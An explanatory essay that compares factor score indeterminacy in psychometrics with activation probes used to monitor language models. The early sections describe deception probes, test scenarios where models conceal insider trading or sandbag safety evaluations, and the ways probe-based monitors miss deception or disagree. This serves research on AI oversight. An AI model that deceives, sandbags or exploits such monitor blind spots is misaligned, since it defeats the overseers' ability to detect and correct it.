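# Whether a model's internal concept scores are determinate enough for safety monitoring

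## Factor scores, activation probes and the question that connects them

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unmeasured ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study intelligence. An activation probe, a much newer tool, is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception or harmful intent, from the numbers a language model computes while processing text. Factor analysis assigns scores to people, and a probe assigns them to texts or conversations. In both fields, even very good evidence for the scores can leave open what score an individual case should have. Psychologists have argued about this problem, called factor score indeterminacy, since 1928. It now has some practical importance outside psychology because AI companies use probes to decide which conversations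 to examine more closely.

### Spearman's g and Wilson's objection

The method grew out of the study of school marks. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who excelled in one subject generally did well in the others, and *High-performing teams*, an article on collective intelligence, traces his theory to this observation. In work first published in 1904, he proposed that a single general ability, g, contributes to performance on every test. He attributed whatever g did not account for in a test to abilities specific to that test, according to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that most psychologists who use g still treat it as a real attribute that causes test performance, and that g usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

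Suppose a thousand pupils sit four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, spatial puzzles and memory for digits. The four marks are the observed variables. In its simplest form, the common factor model treats each mark as the sum of two parts. The first is the pupil's value of the common factor, g, multiplied by a weight that belongs to the test, called its loading. The second is error, which covers everything unrelated to g that affects the pupil's mark on that test, including a real gift for mental arithmetic as well as a bad night's sleep. A pupil's value of g is that pupil's factor score.

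If all the variables are standardized to mean zero and standard deviation one, and the errors are uncorrelated with g and with one another, the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and arithmetic 0.7, their marks correlate at 0.56. If spatial puzzles have a loading of 0.6 and memory 0.5, the other five correlations range from 0.30 to 0.48, and g accounts for about 44% of the variance in the four tests, which is typical. An analyst starts with the correlations and estimates the loadings from them. There are six correlations and only four loadings, so the model could easily fail to fit the data, and a good fit is real evidence for a one-factor description of the tests.

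However, none of this arithmetic uses any pupil's g. A pupil with a vocabulary mark of 1.2 could have a g of 1.0, which contributes 0.8 to the mark and leaves an error of 0.4, or a g of 0.5, which contributes 0.4 and leaves an error of 0.8. Each test supplies one equation like this, so the pupil has four equations and five unknowns (g and the four errors). The errors must also be uncorrelated with g across all thousand pupils, but this still doesn't determine each pupil's g. An analyst can give the pupils different values of g and change their errors to compensate, without changing any loading or correlation.

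The American mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson made this point in *Science* in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*. He had already tried to explain it to Spearman over dinner at Harvard, but nobody at the table could follow him. The debate that followed involved several other statisticians and lasted more than a decade. *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (Steiger, 1979) found that the early literature was mostly forgotten as models with several factors became popular, and that psychologists in the 1970s were repeating many of the same arguments.

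Wilson's objection is about the scores of individual pupils, not the fit of the model. Even if the four tests are related just as Spearman thought, two admissible sets of scores can fit the marks equally well but rank Anna and Ben in opposite orders.

### How a probe produces a reading

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which is usually several thousand numbers long. The numbers mean little individually, but a weighted combination of them can track a property of the text quite closely.

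A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. If h is the activation, w the list of weights, and b the constant, the probe's reading for a token is w·h + b. For example, a toy activation of (2, −1, 0.5) with weights of (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and a constant of −0.3 gives a reading of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The simplest way to score a longer text is to average the readings over its tokens.

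The weights come from labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The developer collects texts that do and don't have the property, labels them 1 and 0, runs them through the language model, and records the activations at one fixed layer, typically near the middle. A logistic function converts each reading into a number between 0 and 1 (a reading of 0.5 becomes 0.62). Training then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty that grows as these numbers move away from the labels, while the language model stays unchanged. Spearman had no such labels, because nobody knew any pupil's true g.

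A developer turns a probe into a monitor by picking a threshold. The system flags any case with a reading above the threshold, and it can then block the reply, run a second classifier or alert a person.

### Two measures of performance

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case has a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

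A monitor needs a threshold, which the AUROC does not involve, so the more practical measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The developer sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of honest cases exceed it and are flagged (the false-positive rate), then measures the share of deceptive cases that are flagged (the true-positive rate).

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive responses at a given threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The researchers replayed transcripts of Google's Gemini through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the activations came from a different model from the one that produced the runs. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports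 a wider gap. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.936 on a dataset with 139 lies but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, and a probe can rank a dataset well even when every reading falls below a threshold set on other text. A probe built by the same method at an earlier layer of the same model had an AUROC of 0.109 on the same dataset, which means it ranked most pairs backwards.

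### A deception probe from start to finish

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a probe that much of the later work on deception probes builds on or tests. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues rebuilt it to check their own code in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), and their account shows that it takes little to build.

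The training data are 306 pairs of very short conversations. In both conversations of a pair, the model's reply is the same true statement, for instance that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. The researchers insert this reply instead of having the model generate it. The preceding instruction asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one conversation, and a dishonest person in the other. Since the replies are identical, any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. The probe is trained to distinguish the two instructions from these activations.

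The original recipe leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that this cuts the statement off before it is clear whether it is true, so the probe learns more about the intention set up by the instruction and less about the content of the sentence. No training example contains a lie. The "deceptive" examples are true sentences that follow an instruction to be dishonest, and the hope is that whatever separates them from the honest examples will also be present when a model deceives someone without being told to.

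The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and it reads layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report that their standard rule, which uses held-out training data, would have led them to layer 4. They chose layer 22 because the probe performed best there on a set of role-play deceptions, and they describe this choice as consistent with the original procedure. To set the threshold, Casademunt and colleagues ran the probe on 1,000 ordinary exchanges from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and chose the value that flagged 1% of them.

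The tests are very different from the training pairs. In the Roleplaying set, the model plays characters who have a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Other sets come from scenarios in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report original AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging. On Roleplaying, the rebuilt probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies at the 1% threshold, which Casademunt and colleagues say matches the original result. The probe transferred strikingly well for a classifier trained on true sentences about subjects such as whales.

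Later results are more mixed. The probe sometimes flags completely honest replies, and Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which it often flagged fiction and harmless role-play. When they applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Different training data don't obviously help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the Roleplaying set itself and got 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

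The retest by von Klinski and colleagues used the original 70-billion-parameter model and asked it to adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probe separated the personas' false answers from the default assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But in that comparison, the persona prompt alone was enough to distinguish the two groups. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Stating a persona's false beliefs isn't strategic deception, so this result doesn't refute the original findings on strategic deception. But it shows that a high AUROC can depend heavily on what else differs between the honest and deceptive cases.

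### Where companies use probes

At least two large developers have deployed probes, both to guard against misuse. Google DeepMind uses them in user-facing versions of Gemini, drawing on research by Kramár and colleagues into detecting prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because the language model already computes the activations. In Kramár and colleagues' most accurate design, the probe's score alone decides a case when it is very high or very low, and a second language model examines only the cases in between, about 8% of them.

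Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage that combines a probe and a classifier. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), explains that using two stages lets the first flag more freely, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

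Neither company's account describes a deception probe in use. Monitoring for deception would rely more heavily on the probe's reading than monitoring for harmful requests does. A second classifier or a person can examine a harmful request in the text, but deception may leave no such trace, which is the main reason for trying to detect it from activations. The reading may then be most of the available evidence.

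### What does one reading show?

Suppose a developer has two deception probes, A and B, for the same language model. Both have the same AUROC and true-positive rate on every labelled test set the developer has. Probe A then scores a new conversation well above the threshold, while probe B scores it well below. The test sets cannot settle the disagreement, because the two probes did equally well on them. If the developer had built only probe A, the conversation would have a high score and nobody would know that a probe with the same test results would disagree.

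This is possible, though how often it happens is an empirical question. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) searched for directions in activation space that encode deception, removing each one before looking for the next. They found from 20 to nearly 100, depending on the model, though these may not all work equally well.

Anna and Ben were in a similar position. The marks supported the model, but the model allowed more than one set of scores, and these sets differed on whether Anna or Ben had more g. The resemblance may not go very deep, since a probe computes its reading from numbers that anyone with access to the network can inspect, whereas nobody observes g. But both the pupil and the conversation raise the question of what any one score shows about an individual case when several scores fit all the available evidence equally well and rank cases differently.

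## How many different factor scores fit the same data

For almost any common factor model, infinitely many sets of factor scores fit the data equally well, even when the model is exactly right and the analyst knows every loading. One can prove this by adding random numbers to the best estimate of the factor that the observed variables allow, then checking that the result still meets every condition of the model. The same algebra shows how much two sets of scores can disagree.

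### The model in symbols

Let x stand for a person's p observed variables, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the m common factors, and ε (epsilon) for the p errors, one for each observed variable. The common factor model is

x = Λξ + ε.

Λ (capital lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each variable and a column for each factor. For the four school tests, p is 4, m is 1, ξ is g, and Λ is the single column 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5.

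The equation rules nothing out without the model's assumptions about how the terms vary across people:

- Each factor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- Each error has a mean of 0 and is uncorrelated with every factor.
- The errors are uncorrelated with one another.

Multiple factors may correlate with each other, and Φ (phi) is the table of their correlations. Ψ (psi) is the table of error covariances, with the error variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, also assumes normal distributions, but notes that the measures of indeterminacy don't depend on that assumption.

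Together, the equation and the assumptions imply that the correlations among the observed variables are

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. With one factor, this is the product rule from the school tests, and an analyst can check it without knowing anyone's factor score. According to Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994), Spearman and other early factor analysts found it almost magical that they could test for a variable without ever observing it. The drawback is that any two sets of scores with the same Λ, Φ and Ψ pass or fail the check together.

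### Counting the unknowns

For each person, the model has p known numbers and p + m unknowns (m factor scores and p errors). Peeters credits Wilson with first describing the problem this way. In the school test example described earlier, there are four equations and five unknowns.

This count doesn't prove that the scores are indeterminate, because it leaves out the assumptions that apply across pupils. Those assumptions add only six conditions for the whole group. With a thousand pupils there are a thousand unknowns, since each pupil's errors follow by subtraction once g is given. The values of g must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation with each of the four tests must equal that test's loading, which is the same as requiring that g be uncorrelated with the four errors. If the marks fit the model exactly, the errors are then automatically uncorrelated with one another.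 Six conditions on a thousand numbers leave 994 dimensions in which the scores can vary.

### The best prediction of the factor

The marks still carry a good deal of information about g. The best linear prediction of g, written ĝ or in general ξ̂, is the weighted sum of the observed variables that correlates most highly with the factor. For one factor, the formula is

ξ̂ = ΛᵀΣ⁻¹x,

which is the ordinary regression of ξ on x. A regression normally requires data on the variable it predicts. Here the model itself supplies the correlations between g and the tests, because they are the loadings. (With several factors, the formula becomes ΦΛᵀΣ⁻¹x.) For the school tests, it works out as

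ĝ = 0.48 × vocabulary + 0.30 × arithmetic + 0.20 × spatial puzzles + 0.14 × memory.

Suppose Anna's standardized marks, in that order, are 1.2, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, and Ben's are 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Then Anna's predicted g is 0.71 and Ben's is 0.59.

The correlation between the prediction and the factor is the determinacy coefficient, ρ (rho). Its square, ρ², is the share of the factor's variance that the observed variables can predict. With one factor and uncorrelated errors, each test contributes its squared loading divided by its error variance, which is one minus the squared loading. If S is the sum of these contributions, then ρ² = S/(1 + S). The four tests contribute 1.78, 0.96, 0.56 and 0.33, so S is 3.63, ρ² is 0.78 and ρ is 0.89.

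The leftover variance, 1 − ρ², is the part of g that no weighted sum of the marks can predict. Here it is 0.22, so the standard deviation is 0.46, which is much larger than the gap of 0.12 between Anna and Ben. If everything is normally distributed, 95% of pupils with Anna's marks have a g between −0.20 and 1.62.

ĝ cannot be taken as g itself, because it does not satisfy the model. Its variance is ρ², or 0.78, but the model requires 1. Peeters shows that the errors it implies also break the model's assumptions, because they correlate with ĝ and with one another. Rescaling ĝ to a variance of 1 doesn't help, because its correlation with vocabulary is 0.90 and the model requires that correlation to equal the loading, 0.80. ĝ is a component, a score computed entirely from the observed variables. Except in special cases, a component cannot be a common factor. According to Steiger, components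 lie within the space of the tests, while common factors have to extend beyond it.

### Constructing a rival set of scores

What ĝ lacks is variance of the right kind. To supply it, give every pupil an extra number, s. These numbers can come from a random number generator, as long as they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the pupils and are uncorrelated with all four tests. Multiply them by the leftover standard deviation and add them to the prediction:

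ξ′ = ξ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) · s.

Define the matching errors by subtraction, as ε′ = x − Λξ′. The new scores then meet each condition of the model:

1. The equation x = Λξ′ + ε′ holds because of how ε′ is defined.
2. ξ̂ and s both have a mean of 0, so ξ′ does too, and so does ε′.
3. The variance of ξ′ is 1. The prediction has variance ρ², the added part has variance 1 − ρ², and the two are uncorrelated because s is uncorrelated with every test.
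4. ξ′ is uncorrelated with the errors. Adding s doesn't change the covariance of the prediction with the tests, which is ΛᵀΣ⁻¹Σ, or simply Λᵀ. Subtracting the contribution of Λξ′, which is also Λᵀ because ξ′ has variance 1, leaves 0.
5. The errors have the right variances and are uncorrelated with one another. Their covariance table is Σ − ΛΛᵀ − ΛΛᵀ + ΛΛᵀ, which equals Σ − ΛΛᵀ, and by the model's own formula this is Ψ.

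The numbers in s are unrelated to ability, but no statistic computed from the marks, the loadings or the correlations gives evidence against ξ′. A second draw of random numbers would give another set of scores that fits just as well.

If s fits the data, so does −s. Suppose the generator gave Anna −0.5 and Ben 0.5. The table shows their scores with these numbers and with the signs reversed.

| Pupil | Predicted g | s | g with s added | g with s subtracted |
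| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 0.71 | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Ben | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Ben is well ahead in one set and Anna in the other, and the errors again absorb the change.

The construction also works with several factors, but the added part then needs one random number per factor for each person, with the right variances and covariances. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* calls the two parts of such a score determinate and indeterminate. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, describes ways to turn one set of factor scores into another, and he has written an R function that carries out the whole procedure. The example in the R Project's *Understanding Factor Score Indeterminacy with Finite Dimensional Vector Spaces* has ten people, six observed variables and two uncorrelated factors. The function produces four sets of scores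 for these people, and regressing the observed variables on any of the four gives the same loadings.

### The lowest possible correlation between two sets

Call the set with the signs reversed ξ″, so that ξ″ = ξ̂ − √(1 − ρ²) · s. Both sets have a variance of 1, so their correlation equals their covariance. The shared prediction contributes ρ² and the opposed random parts contribute −(1 − ρ²), which gives

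γ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

No other pair of solutions can have a lower correlation. Any scores that satisfy the model must have the loadings as their covariances with the tests, so regressing them on the tests always gives the same prediction, ξ̂. The residual, s, is uncorrelated with the tests and has variance 1 − ρ². Two solutions can therefore differ only in s, and they differ most when one s is the negative of the other.

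Louis Guttman introduced the index γ (gamma) in a 1955 paper, but most of the construction is older, according to Peeters's history of the problem. In the 1930s, H. T. H. Piaggio split g into a determinate and an indeterminate part and showed that changing the indeterminate part produces different factors that can all serve as g. Kestelman extended the result to several uncorrelated factors, and Guttman extended it to correlated ones.

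For the school tests, γ is 0.57. This is a worst case, and most pairs of solutions agree more closely. If an analyst draws two versions of s independently for a large group, the versions will be almost uncorrelated, and the resulting sets of scores will correlate at about ρ², or 0.78.

To see how ρ and γ are related, we can draw each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their correlation. Uncorrelated variables are then at right angles. The prediction ξ̂ has length ρ. The added part is at right angles to it and has length √(1 − ρ²), so their sum, the factor, has length 1. The added part can point in any direction at right angles to the tests, so the possible factors form a cone around ξ̂, each at an angle to it whose cosine is ρ. Two factors on opposite sides of the cone are twice that angle apart, so their correlation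 is the cosine of the doubled angle, 2ρ² − 1.

In the school example, each solution is about 28° from the prediction, and opposite solutions are 55° apart. If the scores are normally distributed, dividing the angle between two sets of scores by 180° gives the share of pairs of people that the sets rank in opposite orders. The two most different solutions for the school tests therefore rank about 31% of all pairs of pupils in opposite orders. For two solutions made with independent random numbers, the share is about 21%.

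### More tests and better tests

When all the loadings are equal, the effect of adding tests is easy to calculate. Call the common loading λ. The best prediction then gives every test the same weight, so it is enough to look at the sum of the p tests. The covariance of this sum with the factor is pλ. Its variance is p + p(p − 1)λ², because each test contributes a variance of 1 and each of the p(p − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of λ². Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives

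ρ² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²).

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2023) gives the same formula in a slightly different form. If λ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to p/(p + 3). The last column of the table shows the result of applying the ranking rule to the two most different solutions.

| Tests with a loading of 0.5 | ρ² | ρ | γ | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
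| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 11% |

With three tests, ρ² is exactly 0.5 and γ is 0. Two sets of scores can then both fit the data perfectly and be uncorrelated, even though each correlates at 0.71 with the best prediction. Psychologists would usually consider a correlation of 0.71 strong, so reporting ρ makes the scores seem better determined than they are. When ρ² is below 0.5, γ is negative, and people with high scores in one set tend to have low scores in the other.

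This can happen with loadings that many researchers would accept. In the R example with ten people, three variables have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor, and the other three have loadings of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the other. Revelle's *fsi*, a manual page for the R package psych, uses the same loadings and reports ρ² as 0.77 for the stronger factor and 0.38 for the weaker one, which correspond to γ values of 0.54 and −0.23. A single model can therefore determine one of its factors fairly well and the other very poorly.

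Higher loadings help a lot when there are few tests. With four tests, raising the loadings from 0.5 to 0.8 increases ρ² from 0.57 to 0.88. Adding more tests of the same quality helps less and less. With loadings of 0.5, going from 4 to 20 tests raises ρ² by 0.30, and the next 80 tests raise it by only 0.10. ρ² approaches 1 as the number of tests grows, but it stays below 1 for any finite number of tests if every test contains some error.

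An observed variable with no error can remove the indeterminacy. If a vocabulary test measured g perfectly, each pupil's mark would be that pupil's g, leaving no room for s. Factor analysts call a solution with a zero error variance a Heywood case. When there are several factors, a Heywood case doesn't always remove the indeterminacy. For example, an error-free test that depends equally on two factors gives their sum exactly, but not either one separately. Krijnen, Dijkstra and Gill (1998), in *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis*, set out exactly when a finite number of variables determines the factors, and extended Guttman's proof to Heywood cases.

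### Rotation, error variances and sampling error

Factor models have other kinds of non-uniqueness that are easy to confuse with factor score indeterminacy. Steiger complains that writers committed to the common factor model usually omit at least one kind or describe it in misleading clichés. He treats the kinds as a hierarchy because factor score indeterminacy remains after the analyst has resolved the others.

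Sometimes the data don't even determine the error variances. If there are only two tests and they correlate at 0.56, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 fit because their product is 0.56, but so do loadings of 0.9 and about 0.62. The two pairs imply different error variances, and more data on the same two tests can't show which pair is right. Adding tests usually solves this problem. Steiger's rule is that with p tests and m factors, the error variances are almost certainly unique if (p − m)² is greater than p + m. For the four tests and one factor in the school example, these values are 9 and 5, so the indeterminacy of g there has another source.

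Rotation is a problem only for models with two or more factors, because rotating a single factor can only flip its sign. Suppose a set of tests fits a model with uncorrelated verbal and mathematical factors. An analyst can replace them with two new factors, one proportional to their sum and the other to their difference, and adjust the loadings to match. The new model fits equally well but explains the tests differently. Psychologists usually choose among such versions by looking for simple structure, meaning a table of loadings in which each test depends on only a few factors. Rotation changes the loadings, and anyone who knows the old factor scores can calculate the new ones exactly. The rival scores ξ′ and ξ″, however, have the same loadings, and calculating one set from the other also requires knowing the prediction.

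Factor scores are indeterminate in confirmatory as well as exploratory factor analysis. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which loadings must be zero, and this can rule out rotation altogether. But ξ′ can still be constructed, because the construction uses whatever loadings the model has, however the researcher arrived at them. Peeters lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that indeterminacy affects only exploratory analysis, where the researcher makes no such restrictions.

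Testing more pupils reduces sampling error, so with fifty thousand pupils the estimated loadings would be very close to the true ones. It would not make the factor scores more determinate, because ρ² depends on the loadings and the number of tests, not on the number of pupils. The derivation above already assumed that the loadings and correlations were known exactly. Adding pupils even increases the freedom in the scores, since a million pupils taking the same four tests have a million unknown values of g, still subject to only six conditions.

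### How high ρ should be

Whether this indeterminacy matters depends on how the scores are used. A researcher who only wants to know how strongly the tests relate to g needs only the loadings. Other uses need a score for each person, and *Score Predictor Factor Analysis* gives the examples of selecting someone for a job and choosing a patient's treatment. Because the factor scores are indeterminate, psychologists in practice use a prediction such as ξ̂ and usually measure its quality with ρ.

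A common standard, from Ferrando and Lorenzo-Seva (2018), is a ρ of at least 0.90 for assessing individuals and 0.80 for research, as *Hartmann's Boundaries Questionnaire* reports. The school tests, with a ρ of 0.89, fall just short of the higher threshold. The small difference in ρ between the thresholds corresponds to a large difference in γ. At a ρ of 0.90, γ is 0.62, and the two most different solutions rank 29% of pairs differently. At 0.80, γ is 0.28, and they rank 41% differently.

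Beauducel and Hilger state their benchmarks in terms of ρ². They want the prediction to share at least 50% of its variance with the factor, but consider 80% or 90% more reasonable. Their minimum is the point at which two uncorrelated sets of scores can both fit. Their 90% benchmark corresponds to a ρ of 0.95 and a γ of 0.80, so it is noticeably stricter than the 0.90 threshold for ρ. It is also hard to reach with a short test. Four tests would need loadings of 0.83. (Beauducel and Hilger give the figure as 0.69, but in their formula that is the square of the loading.)

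Published scales often fall near these thresholds. *Psychometric validation of the Loyola Generativity Scale in Chilean teachers* reports ρ from 0.89 to 0.93 for three factors, which corresponds to γ from 0.59 to 0.73, and treats any ρ above 0.90 as excellent. Scores on narrower factors can be much less determinate. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, a study of symptoms of mental disorder in 18-year-olds, found a ρ of 0.83 to 0.89 for a general factor across all the symptoms, but 0.65 to 0.80 for the specific factors that remained after accounting for the general one. The study calls determinacy acceptable in all the models it examined. At a ρ of 0.65, however, γ is about −0.16, so two sets of scores for the same young people could both fit the model perfectly and be negatively correlated with each other.

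Many researchers who use factor scores have never heard of the problem. Waller reports that many textbooks on multivariate statistics teach the common factor model but few mention the problem. He calls this omission "difficult to explain", since Wilson, who was president of the American Statistical Association in 1929, had pointed the problem out almost a century earlier. Steiger, writing in 1994, thought that supporters of the model had long played the problem down and had accepted weak arguments for doing so. Revelle calls the imperfect correlation between factor scores and factors a "dirty little secret" of factor analysis and says that researchers rarely report it. The main factor analysis function in his package now outputs an estimate of ρ² by default.

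## One unknown true score or many equally true ones

Factor analysts agree on the algebra of factor score indeterminacy but not on what the many sets of scores are. Some hold that every set that fits is a separate factor, so no pupil has a single value of g. Others hold that each pupil has exactly one value of g and that the sets only give possible values for it. When two sets give Ben different scores, at least one must be wrong if he has a single true score, but both can be right if every set is a factor.

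Suppose a school wants to offer an advanced course to pupils whose g is at least 1, or one standard deviation above the average. Ben's predicted g is 0.59. An analyst constructs two opposite sets of scores, and Ben's random number is 1.5. In Set A his g is 1.29, which puts him in the top 10% of pupils. In Set B, which reverses the signs of the random numbers, it is −0.11, slightly below average. Both sets fit the marks perfectly, so the school can't tell from the marks whether to offer him a place.

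### Every set that fits is a factor

Guttman, Peter Schönemann, Steiger and Michael Maraun all defended what psychometricians call the alternative solution position. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A common factor of the four tests is any variable that meets the model's conditions. Nothing else is part of the definition.
2. Infinitely many variables meet those conditions.
3. The model gives no reason to prefer one of these variables to another.
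4. "Ben's g" therefore has no single referent, just as "the number whose square is 9" has none, because 3 and −3 both qualify.

The algebra proves that there are infinitely many solutions, and Waller calls them "mathematically exchangeable". The definition is the part that critics can dispute.

One point in favour of the definition is that a rival solution can be a real measurement rather than a set of random numbers. Suppose one researcher measures how fast pupils process information, and another measures how much they read at home. Each measure correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, exactly matching the loadings. Both measures then satisfy every condition of the model, but the correlation between them could be as low as 0.57. Each researcher can claim to have found out what g is, and the factor analysis supports both claims equally.

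Steiger thinks that supporters of factor analysis often confuse finding a factor's loadings with finding the factor. In his view, an analyst knows only the factor's determinate part, which is the weighted sum of the marks, so anyone naming the factor should look at the weights in that sum. The weights can give a different impression from the loadings. The memory test's loading of 0.5 is more than half that of vocabulary, but its weight of 0.14 is less than a third of vocabulary's.

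On this view, the school's rule is faulty because no fact about Ben settles whether his g is at least 1. Both 1.29 and −0.11 are correct values of a common factor. The school can't choose a compromise solution either. The philosopher Kent Johnson points out in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2014) that every solution has an opposite with which it correlates at only γ, so no solution is close to all the others. The school can still rank pupils by a component, such as ĝ or their total marks, and check whether pupils with high values do well on the course. But it should describe the result as a weighted sum of marks, not as a measurement of g.

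### One value for each pupil

In the 1980s the British statistician David Bartholomew developed the main alternative, the posterior position, which starts from a different idea of what g is:

1. Every pupil has one value of g, although nobody can observe it.
2. Before anyone sees Ben's marks, the model describes his g by a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Statisticians call this the prior.
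3. The marks narrow the range of plausible values. The new distribution, the posterior, has a mean of ĝ and a variance of 1 − ρ².
4. Sets A and B are therefore two possibilities for the same unknown values, and at most one of them is right.

According to Peeters, Bartholomew thought that many psychometricians had treated the factor as an unknown parameter when it is a random variable. A parameter, such as a loading, is a fixed feature of the whole population. If data on an unlimited number of pupils can't determine it, something is wrong with the model. A random variable takes a separate value for each pupil, and four marks can't be expected to determine that value exactly. Similarly, a doctor with a crude thermometer can only narrow a patient's temperature to a range, even though the patient has a single temperature.

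Ben's posterior has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The 95% range runs from −0.32 to 1.50, which includes his scores in both sets, and there is a 19% chance that his g is at least 1. Given that chance, the school should turn Ben down unless refusing a qualified pupil is more than about four times as bad as admitting an unqualified one.

In *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, McDonald (1974) had already defended the idea of a single factor. He argued that factors are unobservable and "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On this view, Ben has one g, but no calculation can produce its value. McDonald concluded that Guttman's index, γ, is inconsistent with the probability theory on which the factor model rests, because it compares two solutions as if both could be the factor. If only one can be, we can learn little from a low correlation between them about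 how well anyone can estimate the factor. He wanted to return to older measures which, like ρ, measure how well the tests predict the factor.

McDonald's objection has some force in the school's case, because the school would select pupils by the prediction, not by Set A or Set B. The prediction correlates at 0.89 with the true g whichever solution is the true one. On McDonald's view, the school should act on Ben's 0.59, report ρ alongside it, and not worry about the rival sets. But γ is the right index for the two researchers who measured processing speed and reading at home, because it shows how different two attributes can be when both match the loadings. McDonald could reply that at most one of these attributes is g, but the four tests could not show which.

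### The 1996 exchange

In 1996 the journal *Multivariate Behavioral Research* published a special issue on the dispute, with a target article by Maraun and commentaries from both sides. Peeters describes it as the last inclusive treatment of the problem in psychometrics.

Maraun argued that the dispute depends on the criterion for calling one variable a common factor of others. The model's equations supply this criterion, and every solution meets it. In his view, supporters of the posterior position arrive at a single factor only by mixing the criterion with metaphors, analogies and meanings of "factor" from outside the model. An obvious example is the idea that a factor is a hidden cause. That may be a reasonable idea about pupils, but it isn't one of the model's equations, so it doesn't disqualify Set A or Set B.

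McDonald replied that if psychologists had to give up common factors because of indeterminacy, they would also have to give up almost all their methods of measurement. These include item response theory, a family of models that test developers use to score many large standardized exams. The models relate a person's chance of answering each question correctly to an unobserved ability, which a finite number of answers cannot determine exactly.

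McDonald was right that the problem is widespread. Ward shows in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* that it also affects the "universe scores" of generalizability theory, which separates a person's stable score from the variation between measurements. The less reliable the data, the less determinate these scores are. The same holds for the simplest model of a test, in which each mark is a true score plus error. A test with a reliability of 0.80, which many psychologists would accept, has a ρ² of 0.80 and so a γ of 0.60. Two sets of true scores can fit the test's results perfectly and share only 36% of their variance.

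McDonald's reply shows that anyone who rejects factor scores for being indeterminate must, to be consistent, also reject ability scores from item response theory. But Maraun's conclusion could still be true, because the reply does not show that either kind of score has a unique value. McDonald proposed defining an attribute by the domain of behaviour that the tests sample, which would give g a meaning beyond the equations. He admitted that this requires clearer concepts than most researchers have.

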